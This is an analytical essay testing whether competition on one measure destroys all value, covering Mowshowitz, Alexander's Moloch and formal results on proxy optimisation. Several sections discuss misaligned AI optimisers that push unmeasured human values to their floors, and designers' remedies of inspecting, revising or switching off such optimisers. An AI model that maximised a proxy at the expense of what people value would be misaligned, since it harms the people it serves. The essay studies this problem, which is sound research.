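# Does competition on a single measure destroy all other value? The mathematical claim and its assumptions

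## The claim and the argument behind it

In economics textbooks, perfect competition is a model of a market in which so many sellers offer the same good to such well-informed buyers that no seller can charge more than the rest. In *Perfect Competition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) claimed that such competition destroys all value beyond the axis of competition, meaning the measure that decides who wins. He concluded that it therefore, "for any compactly defined axis of competition we know about, destroys all value", and called this mathematically true. Since value plainly remains in the world, he inferred that the competition we live under must be imperfect.

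The inference is valid. If perfect competition would leave nothing of value, and something of value remains, then competition has not been perfect. But the same observation is consistent with the claim being false, since anyone who thinks perfect competition leaves plenty of value intact also expects to find some. The survival of value therefore cannot support the claim, which needs an argument. The post contains no proof, and its wording is more careful than "mathematically true" suggests. It limits the claim to axes "we know about", and in the preceding post, *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz (2019) wrote that every simple optimisation target "yet suggested" would destroy all value if fully implemented. Both phrases cover only the candidates considered so far, whereas a theorem would also cover those nobody has suggested yet.

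Mowshowitz holds that competition is good and necessary, and that imperfect competition created whatever value there is, a claim he said he had not yet justified. He predicted the loss of all value only for a world that runs entirely on perfect competition, where every consumer is also a producer fighting to survive. In *Perfect Competition* he called this an incredibly strong and alien assumption. Even there he limited the loss to "those within" such a world, since outsiders could still enjoy what it produced. He thinks one perfectly competitive wheat market inside an ordinary society may be an excellent way to get cheap wheat.

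### Alexander's island of rats

Mowshowitz took the idea from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014), who published *Meditations on Moloch* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Moloch comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and stands for any system that all its members hate but none of them can change. Alexander collected fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops and cancer, and found one principle behind them. In a competition for some X, competitors get a chance to sacrifice another value for more X. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse die out. Eventually all the remaining competitors have made the sacrifice, so the value is gone and their relative standing is about the same as before.

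His clearest case builds on Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument about population. As *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) summarizes it, if resources grow only linearly while population grows exponentially, population will fairly soon reach the limit of resources, and general poverty will then check its growth.

Alexander imagines rats on an island full of food. The first rats lounge, eat and make art. Each has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations the population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed, so some of each new generation must die. One sect gives up art and spends the time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, so its share of the population grows until no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to bring art back dies out within a few generations. So does a sect that limits itself to two children per couple,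 and one that eats fewer nuts because the island's supply is running out.

Alexander adds selection to Malthus's argument, which ends in poverty. Poor rats might go on painting. For art to disappear, the sects have to differ, children have to keep their parents' ways, and making art has to lower a rat's chances of survival. No rat has to want this outcome or be selfish, which weakens one objection. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* complains that Alexander seems to assume behaviour that is 100% selfish, and proposes that setting the figure at just 95% goes a long way towards a happier ending. On the island it would not, because the artists die out whatever the rats' motives. The objection is stronger when applied to people, because a buyer who cares how a thing was made can keep a scrupulous seller in business.

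Alexander presented the rats as a pure theoretical limit and said that evolution is not quite so harsh. He also asked why human society has not reached the bottom already, and gave four reasons:

- Excess resources: a windfall, like a whale carcass sinking to the sea floor, can for a while feed everyone so well that a habit such as art costs nobody their life.
- Physical limits: cruelty stops paying at some point, because slaves without food and sleep do less work.
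- Competition for customers or voters: firms and politicians win partly by giving people what they want, so the contest itself protects some of it.
- Coordination: people can agree on rules and punish whoever breaks them, as a government does with polluters.

Alexander expected advancing technology to erode the first three, and by the end of the essay he placed his hope for coordination in a future machine superintelligence that shares human values. Mowshowitz thinks the list is incomplete. He also replaced Alexander's inexact phrase, "sufficiently intense" competition, with the economists' term, which has a definition that people can check a market against.

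### The terms, on a street of bakeries

Suppose every bakery on a street sells the same plain loaf. An attribute is any feature of the world that someone values and that can vary in degree, such as the cheapness of bread, the baker's free time or the cleanliness of the kitchen. The axis of competition is the single criterion that decides who wins or survives. Here it is price, because buyers choose the cheapest loaf. Free time and cleanliness are off-axis attributes, which people value but which don't directly affect which bakery stays open.

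Some invented numbers help. Flour costs €1 a loaf. Rent, fuel and the baker's own keep come to €60 a day. A baker turns out ten loaves an hour and has sixteen waking hours, of which *h* stay free. The lowest price *p* at which the baker breaks even is then

*p* = 1 + 60 / (10 × (16 − *h*)) = 1 + 6 / (16 − *h*).

Eight free hours go with a price of €1.75, four with €1.50, and one with €1.40.

The feasible set contains every combination of attributes that resources and physics allow, which on this street means every pair of price and free time on or above that curve. The curve is the frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, so a baker there can cut the price only by giving up free time. A baker who burns a tenth of the loaves is not on the frontier, and can cut the price by watching the oven more closely and still get home at the same hour.

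Free time also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. Bodily needs set this floor at, say, one hour for eating and washing. A law that shut the ovens after twelve hours would raise it to four hours.

*Perfect Competition* lists the conditions of the textbook model: many buyers and sellers, identical goods, full information, free entry and exit, a single price, costless transport and no restrictions on trade. Together they force the price down to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A baker on such a street who charges €1.75 in order to keep eight hours free loses every customer to a neighbour at €1.50, and newcomers keep opening shops for as long as someone can undercut. While the going price is still €1.75, each baker has slack, meaning resources that a competitor can spend on something other than winning and still survive. Here the slack is seven hours a day beyond what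 the body demands. At €1.40 there is none, and every baker is down to one free hour. (This assumes that the bakers have no better living to go to. Whether competition really pushes wages and profits that far is a dispute within the theory of markets.)

Choosing the axis is harder than the bakery example suggests. An early respondent to Alexander, in *Moloch*, asked whether winning takes a maximum on one measure or a minimum on each of several, and used election campaigns as the example. If appearance alone can win an election, the candidate can hold any positions. If different groups of voters each demand a minimum of something different, the campaign needs some substance as well as some appearance. Likewise, buyers who refuse bread with sawdust in it make purity part of the axis, up to the level they will accept. A defender of the claim can therefore say that any attribute that survives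 must have been on the axis all along, but this makes the claim true by definition and uninformative about the world. Testing the claim requires naming the axis before looking at what survives.

"Compactly defined" means that a short description is enough to specify the thing. The price of a loaf is compactly defined, but according to Mowshowitz, the whole of what people value is not. The phrase is unrelated to the compact sets that appear in mathematical theorems about optimisation. In ordinary space, a compact set is one that is closed, meaning it includes its own edge, and bounded, meaning it does not extend to infinity. The set of whole numbers has a very short description but is not compact, and a compact set can have an outline too irregular for any short description to capture.

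### The argument in five premises

The fullest statement of the reasoning is in the comments under Mowshowitz's post. A reader there asked how a price equal to marginal cost could prove mathematically that all value is gone, given that buyers still get goods worth more to them than they pay. Mowshowitz answered that by value he had not meant profit. He was asserting that value is fragile, and pointing out what powerful optimisation does to the things it leaves out. Put in order, with a name for each step, his reply comes to this:

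1. (Pressure) Competition acts as a strong optimiser of X: it pushes X, the axis, as far as X will go.
2. (Short target) X has a short definition.
3. (Omission) What people value has no short definition, so some important value Y is missing from X.
4. (Sacrifice) Strong enough optimisation of X sacrifices what is missing from X.
5. (Fragility) Value is fragile, so losing Y means losing everything.

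It follows that strong enough competition on X destroys all value.

The argument depends very little on the textbook result about prices. That result enters only through the premise Pressure, which draws on the remark in *Perfect Competition* that perfect competition is at core a special case of perfect optimisation. The other four premises would be the same if the optimiser were a breeder, a planner or a machine.

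Mowshowitz himself thinks that Pressure fails in the world as it is. His first example of a highly imperfect market is the farmers' market, which others cite as a nearly perfect one. He also argues that extreme competition undermines itself. When it leaves room only for short-term selfishness, people stop raising children, repairing infrastructure and defending norms. Then a new threat arrives, the order collapses, and the cycle starts again. To last, a society needs enough surplus to bring up the next generation and absorb bad luck. He does not think this limit on competition is guaranteed to last, because a more static and technologically advanced future might have no such shocks. Two of Alexander's four reasons also count against Pressure, since windfalls relax competition and coordination restrains it.

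The assumption that the target is short is easy to grant for price or votes. The argument depends more on the assumption that the target omits something people care about. The support for this is the same search through candidates, since nobody has yet written down a simple target that contains all of it. That is decent evidence, but it doesn't show that no such target exists.

Sacrifice contains most of the mechanism. Mowshowitz argues that if we optimise for X and are indifferent to Y, we by default optimise against every Y that uses resources, because those resources could have gone to X. An hour the baker spends at home, for example, is an hour not spent baking. Mowshowitz allows two exceptions. We may deliberately optimise for Y as well, or X and Y may be related so that pursuing X gives us no reason to work against Y. Cleanliness could fall under the second exception. If mice in a dirty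 kitchen spoil the flour, the cheapest baker keeps a clean kitchen even though no buyer looks inside. Alexander's third reason is a version of the same exception, because a firm that competes for customers has to serve some of their values to win.

Mowshowitz also says that any Y we value uses resources, which is less obvious than he suggests. A baker can hum while kneading without having to charge more for the bread. Competition on price doesn't protect the humming, but it doesn't discourage it either. He could reply that under enough pressure even humming matters, because it takes a little breath. He may be right, but that is an empirical claim, and someone would have to establish it separately for each attribute.

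Mowshowitz conceded in the same reply that a reader might reasonably deny Fragility or say that nobody had proved it. He suggested that such a reader could still reach a similar conclusion by arguing from subsistence wages, or from the inability of a society without slack to survive shocks. The reader could also pick a particular Y whose loss would plainly be the end of everything. One candidate, from Alexander's essay, is consciousness, the last thing competition might strip away.

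### A narrow claim and a broad one

Without Fragility, the first four premises support only the narrow claim that competition drives every off-axis attribute to its lowest possible level. The broad claim, that competition on the axis leaves nothing of value at all, also needs Fragility. Mowshowitz's opening lines contain both claims. He credits Alexander with the point that perfect competition destroys all value beyond the axis, and in the next sentence he moves to the destruction of all value, linking the two only with the word "which".

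On the street of bakeries, the narrow claim is true of free time. Bread costs €1.40, and every baker has a bad life with only one free hour a day. But to call the street worthless, one has to believe that cheap bread and an hour's rest count for nothing once the other seven free hours are gone, and no fact about baking can establish that. If the law sets a floor of four free hours a day, the narrow claim still holds because free time has fallen to the lowest level allowed, but a defender of the broad claim must now show that a life with four free hours a day is worth nothing.

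The broad claim is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it requires only one important attribute to fall to a ruinous level, whereas the narrow claim covers every attribute other than the one being competed on. If one of those other attributes thrived under truly perfect competition, the narrow claim would be false, but the broad claim would still hold as long as something else essential had been lost.

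Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Theorems about optimisation bear on Sacrifice. Given assumptions about the feasible set, they establish what happens to a variable that the optimiser ignores. They hold for any optimiser, so they cannot show that a market is one. Market theory and models of selection bear on Pressure, because they address whether, and how quickly, competition among many separate parties adds up to strong optimisation of a single thing. A controlled experiment, or a breeder who selects cows for milk yield alone, can impose the pressure by design, and an observer can then see what happens to the other attributes. Studies of real markets are hard to interpret because they test Pressure and Sacrifice together. If an attribute outside the measure survives, competition may have been too weak to remove it, or the attribute may never have hindered optimisation.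 Fragility is a thesis about what makes an outcome worth having, so the case for or against it has to come from philosophical argument.

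## What theorems about optimisation prove

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closest to proving the premise Sacrifice, that strong enough optimisation of X sacrifices what X leaves out. Its motivating case is a designer who gives a robot an incomplete goal. The model contains one optimiser and no competitors, and it takes the premise Pressure for granted by assuming that this optimiser pushes its target as far as possible.

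### The model

A state of the world is a list *s* of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, with higher numbers better. Three further ingredients complete the picture:

- A constraint function *C*, which is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible when *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. One can read *C* as resources used minus resources available, so that more of anything uses something up.
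- A floor *b* for each attribute.
- A utility function *U*, also continuous and rising with every attribute, which gives the true value of each state.

The optimiser maximises a proxy rather than *U* itself. The proxy stands in for everything people value, but it rises with *J* of the *L* attributes and ignores the rest. From some starting state, the optimiser moves the world continuously through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route.

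The street of bakeries fits this model with *L* = 2 and *J* = 1. The attributes are cheapness and the baker's free time *h*, the proxy is cheapness alone, and the constraint is 1 + 6 / (16 − *h*) − *p* ≤ 0. The left side rises when the price *p* falls or when the baker takes another hour off.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

According to Theorem 1, if the process settles at some state *s*\*, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

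1. Suppose an omitted attribute *k* ends above its floor.
2. Lower *k* by a small amount ε that keeps it above the floor. Since *C* rises with every attribute, *C* is now strictly below zero, which means that some resources are free.
3. Since *C* is continuous, an attribute *j* that the proxy counts can rise by some small amount δ before *C* reaches zero. The new state is therefore feasible.
4. The proxy ignores *k* and rises with *j*, so its value in the new state is higher than in *s*\*.
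5. But the optimiser pushes the proxy to its highest feasible value, so no feasible state can beat *s*\*. This contradicts step 4.

If the bakers on a street compete only on price, a baker who still has a spare minute can give it up to lower the price of a loaf by a fraction of a cent, so the competition has not yet reached its end point.

Theorem 1 proves the narrow claim for a single optimiser. The proof does not use *U*, so it gives no information about whether the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". The proof also puts no lower limit on δ, so a baker would give up an hour of sleep to earn an extra thousandth of a cent. This makes the theorem strong, but also dependent on an optimiser that takes every gain, however small.

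### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 comes closer to the broad claim. It applies to any proxy that omits at least one attribute. For any level of utility *u*, however low, and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy guarantees that utility ends at or below *u* if the floor under that attribute is low enough. (If the proxy repeatedly returns to its highest value without staying there, utility repeatedly falls to *u* or below.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this guarantee holds if and only if, for every *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

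Compactness produces the guarantee because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. If the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy value among them. Moving a little from the omitted attribute to one that the proxy counts, as in Theorem 1, then raises the proxy above its value at any state in the set, provided the floor leaves room for the cut. An optimiser that approaches the highest feasible proxy value must therefore end up at states with utility below *u*. If the set is not compact for some *u*, there is an endless path along which utility keeps returning to *u* or better. An incomplete proxy can be constructed that grows along that path, so the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

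Two small examples show the difference. In both, utility is *s*₁ + *s*₂ and the optimiser maximises *s*₁ alone.

In the first, the constraint is exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) ≤ 2. This is like dividing two kilos of flour between two uses, where the value of each use is the logarithm of the kilos it gets. Total utility is highest, at 0, when each use gets one kilo. The optimiser instead drives *s*₂ to its floor and moves the flour to the first use, but *s*₁ can never exceed 0.693, the logarithm of 2, because there are only two kilos.

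In the second case, the constraint is *s*₁ + *s*₂ ≤ 0, so the attributes trade off one for one. The best total is again 0.

| Floor on *s*₂ | Curved constraint: final *s*₁ | Curved constraint: total | Straight constraint: final *s*₁ | Straight constraint: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.490 | −0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 | 5 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 | 10 | 0 |

The narrow claim is true in both worlds, since *s*₂ always ends at its floor. Under the straight constraint, the optimiser that ignores *s*₂ still reaches the highest possible total. Under the curved constraint, the total falls as far as the floor allows, while *s*₁ gains almost nothing more. The difference is due to compactness. With the straight constraint, the feasible states with a total of at least −1 form an unbounded strip between two parallel lines. With the curved one, neither attribute can exceed 0.693,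 so a total of at least *u* requires each attribute to be at least *u* − 0.693, and the set of states that reach that total is bounded.

Proposition 1 connects this geometry to the economist's idea of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by what that little more adds to *C*. It measures how much good one unit of resources does there. The sets are compact if three conditions hold together:

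- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero.
- *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, so that the value and the cost of one do not depend on the level of another.
- The cost of a further unit of any attribute never drops below some fixed positive amount.

The reasoning is that no attribute can rise forever unless another falls. The gains from the rising attribute shrink towards zero, while each unit taken from the falling one does at least as much harm as the one before, so a trade that may be worthwhile at first eventually does far more harm than good. The straight constraint fails the first condition because every sensitivity is 1 at every level. The curved constraint meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because exp(*s*₂) flattens out as *s*₂ falls and further cuts free almost no flour. The three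 conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary, and the curved constraint's sets are still compact, so Theorem 2 applies to it.

The bakeries also have diminishing returns. A baker who goes from eight free hours to seven cuts the price of a loaf by about 8 cents, while going from two to one cuts it by about 3 cents. But free time can't fall without limit, and Theorem 2 guarantees unlimited loss only where the floor is low enough to allow it.

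How low a floor is depends on what people value. In the flour example, a floor of −5 leaves seven grams for the second use, and a floor of −10 leaves a twentieth of a gram. Physically, both amounts are close to zero, but the logarithm makes the difference between them large. If having no flour for the second use were only modestly worse than having a kilo, the loss would be limited to that modest amount. Whether human values behave like these logarithms, or combine in some other way, is not a question about optimisation. The model also has no level of utility that marks a worthless world, so Theorem 2 comes no closer to "destroys all value" than "below any chosen level".

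### What happens when an assumption fails

In a report published by NeurIPS, the first referee of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) wrote that the assumptions of strict increase in every attribute "are doing a lot of work", and that the theorems come close to restating their assumptions. In the referee's paraphrase of Theorem 1, if moving in one direction always makes more room for gains in the others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. This is a fair description, and it shows that anyone applying the theorem to a real competition has to check that the assumptions hold there.

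The theorems do not apply to an attribute that helps the measure being optimised. For example, cleanliness can make bread cheaper to produce where mice get at the flour. Suppose scrubbing also costs money, so that bread is cheapest at a cleanliness of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Lowering cleanliness below 3 then uses up resources instead of freeing them, and step 2 of the proof breaks down. The optimiser moves cleanliness to 3 whether it starts above or below that level, however low it is allowed to go. Optimisation therefore protects such an attribute only up to the level that best serves the measure, and customers get a 3 even if their health needs a 5.

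Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration, a website that recommends content, has this feature. The website has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. In their plots, optimising any two attributes eventually leaves utility below its starting level, and they present this as a case of Theorem 2. But the model requires a constraint that rises with each attribute, and this one does not do so below zero, because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls. An optimiser that maximises revenue plus engagement quality would leave diversity and well-being at zero, even if they were allowed to fall far lower, because lowering them would use up capacity. Utility would be 14.1, compared with a best possible 20. This loss is consistent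 with their plots, but it is limited.

The theorem also doesn't cover an attribute that uses no resources needed for the measure, such as the baker's humming, because lowering it frees nothing. The model doesn't specify the path the optimiser takes, so such an attribute could end up at any level, including its minimum by accident. If humming does use a little breath, Theorem 1 applies again, because the proof works for any amount above zero. But the gain from silence is then equally small, and only an optimiser that exhausts every gain would make the change. If the pressure is strong but not exhaustive, attributes that use very few resources may well survive.

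If the floor is high, the narrow claim is still true but matters much less. With a floor of −0.1 on *s*₂ in the flour example, the omitted attribute falls all the way to the floor, as Theorem 1 requires, but the total ends at −0.009, a loss nobody would notice. A law on opening hours sets a floor of this kind, if the legislators choose the level well.

Slack at the start can delay the sacrifice of other attributes. Suppose the flour example begins at *s*₁ = −1 and *s*₂ = −1, which uses only 0.74 of the two kilos and gives a total of −2. The optimiser can raise *s*₁ to 0.49 without changing *s*₂, which improves the total to −0.51. The world is then at the frontier, where any further gain in *s*₁ requires a cut in *s*₂. With a floor of −5, the total ends at −4.31, much worse than where it began. The axis and the other attributes can therefore improve together for a long time before the sacrifice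 starts, so a good record up to now is weak evidence about what happens later. But the model also permits an optimiser to cut *s*₂ from the start, even when there is slack.

The frontier explains why trade-offs become unavoidable, but the optimiser determines which end of it the world moves towards. A planner who cared about both attributes would stop at the even division. The frontier can also move, whereas the model keeps *C* fixed. If the two kilos of flour grew to about 148, the total would return to 0 even with *s*₂ stuck at −5. Alexander expected technology to erode the current protections for values, but technology also moves the frontier outwards. A theorem with a fixed constraint cannot show which effect is larger.

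Optimising an incomplete measure can increase total value if the optimiser stops early enough. Suppose the world starts on the frontier with *s*₂ at 0.6 and *s*₁ at −1.73, for a total of −1.13. Maximising *s*₁ raises the total until the flour is evenly divided and the total is 0. The total then declines, returning to −1.13 when *s*₂ has fallen to −1.73. If the optimiser stops anywhere between these two points, the total is higher than it was at the start, even though the optimiser pursued only one of the two things that matter.

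In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a general result of this kind, which they named Goldilocks' law. In their model, a designer gives an agent limited information about what the designer values, and the agent optimises a proxy built from that information. However little information the designer gives, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure produce a better result than the best course of action chosen without that information. The only condition is that the courses of action that look equally good without the information sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem guarantees that a suitable level of pressure exists, but somebody still has to find it and keep the optimiser at that level.

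### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to keep an incomplete proxy from doing harm. For both, they assume that *U* is concave and *C* is convex, which roughly means diminishing returns and rising costs, and that the sets in Theorem 2 are compact.

Their simplest remedy is to forbid the optimiser to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting levels, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. In the flour example that starts at −1 and −1, *s*₁ rises to 0.49 and then stops. But the optimiser has to hold constant a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. A NeurIPS referee added that holding them constant might itself be unwelcome. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the optimiser would have to keep cutting the tree back to its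 original height.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy as conditions change. At regular intervals the designer inspects the state of the world, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. Without further assumptions this does not help, because the optimiser might ruin an omitted attribute between two inspections for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice is to switch the optimiser off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, one that reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so increases an attribute included in the proxy. They then prove that if the proxy consists of the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility.

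In the flour example that starts at the wrong end of the frontier, a gram moved to the neglected use does about ten times as much good as a gram left where it is, so the designer should name *s*₁ as the target and withdraw it once the two sensitivities are equal. The world must also change little between inspections. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, called it interesting that the frequency of inspections matters even when the optimiser could reverse every move.

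Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. In each round, the designer names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most, while holding all other attributes fixed. With enough rounds, this process converges on the best feasible state.

The NeurIPS referee who raised the problem of the tree also objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing *U* and *C*, and a designer who knew *U* could simply make it the target. The objection overstates the problem a little, because people can often tell what they are most short of without being able to write down everything they value. Competition raises a further difficulty, because a robot's designer can change its target, but no one on the street of bakeries has the authority to make free time the axis next month. A government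 can hold a particular attribute at a set level, which is the first remedy applied to one item on the list.

### Measures that omit nothing

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model allows too narrow a range of proxies, because a simplified measure might count every attribute and still get their relative importance wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume that the feasible set is bounded, so no attribute can fall forever, and that the proxy rises with every attribute people value. They proved that optimising some such proxy is sure to bring utility down to a given level or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has utility that low.

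In their example, a restaurant manager cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the manager's objective gives the two the wrong relative weights, the plan that scores best on it is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

This means that the argument in five premises does not strictly need Omission. An axis could include every value and still lead to the worst point on the frontier. But the optimiser always ends on the frontier, and the worst point there is usually better than the worst feasible state. The two are the same only when the feasible set contains a state that no other state beats on every attribute and that itself beats no other. Cross and colleagues call feasible sets with this shape possible but "not terribly natural".

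Theorem 2 also covers every incomplete proxy, given a low enough floor, while Cross and colleagues show only that at least one harmful proxy exists among all those that count everything. They acknowledge this limit and make no claim about how likely anyone is to end up with the harmful one. The same limit applies to another of their results. In a bounded, continuous world, a proxy can match true value as closely as one likes over almost all states and still be catastrophic, because it can have a narrow spike of false value at the worst state. As a simplified example, suppose a railway junction has four settings. The proxy agrees with the humans about three of them but rates the fourth highest, and the fourth makes the trains collide. Nothing in the proof suggests that a simple measure like price has such a spike.

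Another group of theorems leaves out the attributes and treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. These theorems formalise Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation by considering only the cases that score above a threshold on the proxy, and repeatedly raising that threshold. The possible outcomes range from the goal rising to its maximum to the goal falling to its minimum.

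*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome of optimising a flawed measure depends on the tail of the error, meaning how probable very large errors are compared with very large values of the goal. Suppose a school picks pupils by exam score. If flukes are small and talent varies widely, the very highest scorers are the most talented. If enormous flukes are more common than enormous talent, the highest scorers are mostly lucky, and raising the cutoff further doesn't make them more talented on average. If the tail is heavier still, raising the cutoff lowers their average talent. So unlimited pressure on a flawed measure can lead to the best outcome, the worst one or something ordinary, and we can't tell which without knowing the errors. These results therefore don't support a claim about every simple measure.

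### Whether a short target must fail

None of the results so far uses Mowshowitz's phrase "compactly defined". In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a proxy can be arbitrarily complicated as long as it leaves out an attribute. The theorem closest to Mowshowitz's wording is another by Marklund and colleagues, who ask how many bits of information about the designer's values a proxy needs before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it.

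They assign each possible outcome a reward and set a safety threshold. The threshold lies above what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective, and no higher than what the best uninformed behaviour achieves. For the proxy to reach the threshold on average, they prove, the information in it must be at least

(1 / *a*) × *D* bits.

Here *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent can bring it about if it tries. *D* measures how far the threshold lies above the result of arbitrary optimisation, and grows without limit as that result approaches zero. The factor 1 / *a* appears because a safe outcome the agent knows about may turn out to be impossible, so the agent needs a list of alternatives. The list must be longer when each outcome is harder to attain.

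Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.5, arbitrary optimisation yields 0.01 and the most attainable outcome has a chance of one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, which is the size of a small photograph and vastly more than it takes to write "the cheapest loaf wins". Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, they suppose that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

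If the theorem applied to human values, it would largely establish that no short target is safe to maximise without limit. But it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Values assigned this way have no pattern and therefore no short description, so much of the conclusion is already contained in the assumption.

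Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax it by grouping similar outcomes into clusters that share a reward. The bound keeps its form, and they argue that it remains very large. But the clusters are still independent of one another, and ordinary values are not independent in this way. Someone who minds hunger on a street with bakeries will also mind it in a city without any, so this one fact about the person partly determines how they value an enormous number of outcomes.

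## How much is lost when one value is left out

If competition on a short measure pushes an omitted value to its floor, the narrow claim is true of that value. The broad claim, that nothing worth having remains, also needs Mowshowitz's premise Fragility, that losing one important part of value means losing all of it. The idea comes from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence. Cross and colleagues credit him with introducing this use of the word "fragile".

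### Minds that lack one human value

According to Yudkowsky, the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. To illustrate this, he imagines several minds, each of which has nearly all of our values but lacks one, and can arrange the whole future as it likes.

One hypothetical mind has every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It settles on one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants all the feelings that humans enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything outside it. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but none of this has happened. A third cares about everything we do except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not quite sure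 whether such a mind is possible.

These examples will persuade some readers more than others. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, would call the endlessly repeated experience a triumph and wouldn't mind that the lover is imaginary. Someone who hates repetition might still think a billion years of joy worth something. Almost everyone would call the universe without experience worthless, but it is also the one example that may be impossible.

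Yudkowsky also claims less than Mowshowitz's argument needs. He thinks that losing any one of several values would ruin everything, but that losing some others would not. Mowshowitz's argument therefore works only if the measure of competition omits one of the critical values and competition then destroys that value. The omission is easy to establish for price, which doesn't measure novelty, real friendship or conscious experience. The destruction is harder to establish, because nobody knows whether consciousness puts a competitor at a disadvantage, or whether a competitor could do without it.

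One reply to Yudkowsky is that competition would preserve boredom. Boredom evolved because it was useful, so minds without it should lose out to minds that keep exploring. He answers that an efficient maximiser would explore only until further search isn't worth the effort, then repeat the best option it has found. He regards the human wish for novelty for its own sake as a peculiarity of our evolution. If he is right, competition protects curiosity only to the extent that it helps a mind win.

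In the post, Yudkowsky mostly states his conclusion rather than arguing for it. He writes that the full defence relies on three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog, and he doesn't repeat it. His scenario also differs from ordinary competition because nobody is left who holds the missing value and could act on it. A baker with one free hour a day still wants eight and would take them if the pressure eased. Alexander's rats are closer to Yudkowsky's case, since the artists die out and no remaining rat would bring art back.

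### Sums, products and mixtures

How much a missing value matters depends on how values combine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation website can illustrate this. The website has four attributes, whose squares can sum to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that an optimiser maximises only some of the four, weighted equally. Those attributes then split the 100 evenly, and the others drop to zero. The calculation below adapts their example and is not one of their results.

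| How the four attributes combine | Optimiser counts one | Counts two | Counts three | Counts all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 20 |
| Partial substitutes | 2.5 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 20 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 625 |

The middle row adds the square roots of the attributes, squares the sum and divides by four, which rewards balance without requiring it. The final state of the world is the same within each column, so the narrow claim is equally true in all three rows. But leaving out one attribute of four loses 13% of the best possible value in the top row, 35% in the middle row and all of it in the bottom row. The broad claim follows only if value works like a product. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) also connects these two ideas, by placing a section on value as the product of factors under the heading "Eutopia is fragile".

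A formula that mixes addition and multiplication fits Yudkowsky's wording better than a pure product does. Suppose value is one attribute, such as conscious experience, multiplied by the sum of the other three. The world then keeps 77% of its best possible value if the optimiser leaves out one of those three, but none of it if the optimiser leaves out conscious experience.

Even if value is a pure product of attributes, it falls to zero only when one of them reaches exactly zero. Suppose that biology or law keeps every attribute at 1 or above. An optimiser that counts three attributes then leaves about 30% of the best possible value, and one that counts a single attribute leaves less than 2%. Competition on a narrow measure is closer to the second case, because the measure omits nearly everything. Moderate losses also multiply. If value is a product of ten attributes and each falls to half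 its ideal level, less than a thousandth of the ideal value is left. A defender of the broad claim therefore doesn't need to assume that any one value is critical, as long as value is a product of many things and competition damages most of them.

No theorem can settle which of these forms describes human values. The mixture of a few essentials and many substitutes seems the most plausible, because people readily exchange gardening for music, but no amount of music makes up for having no food. If so, the broad claim is harder to defend, because several obvious essentials, such as food and sleep, are also things a competitor needs to compete.

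### Leaving a value out and giving it too little weight

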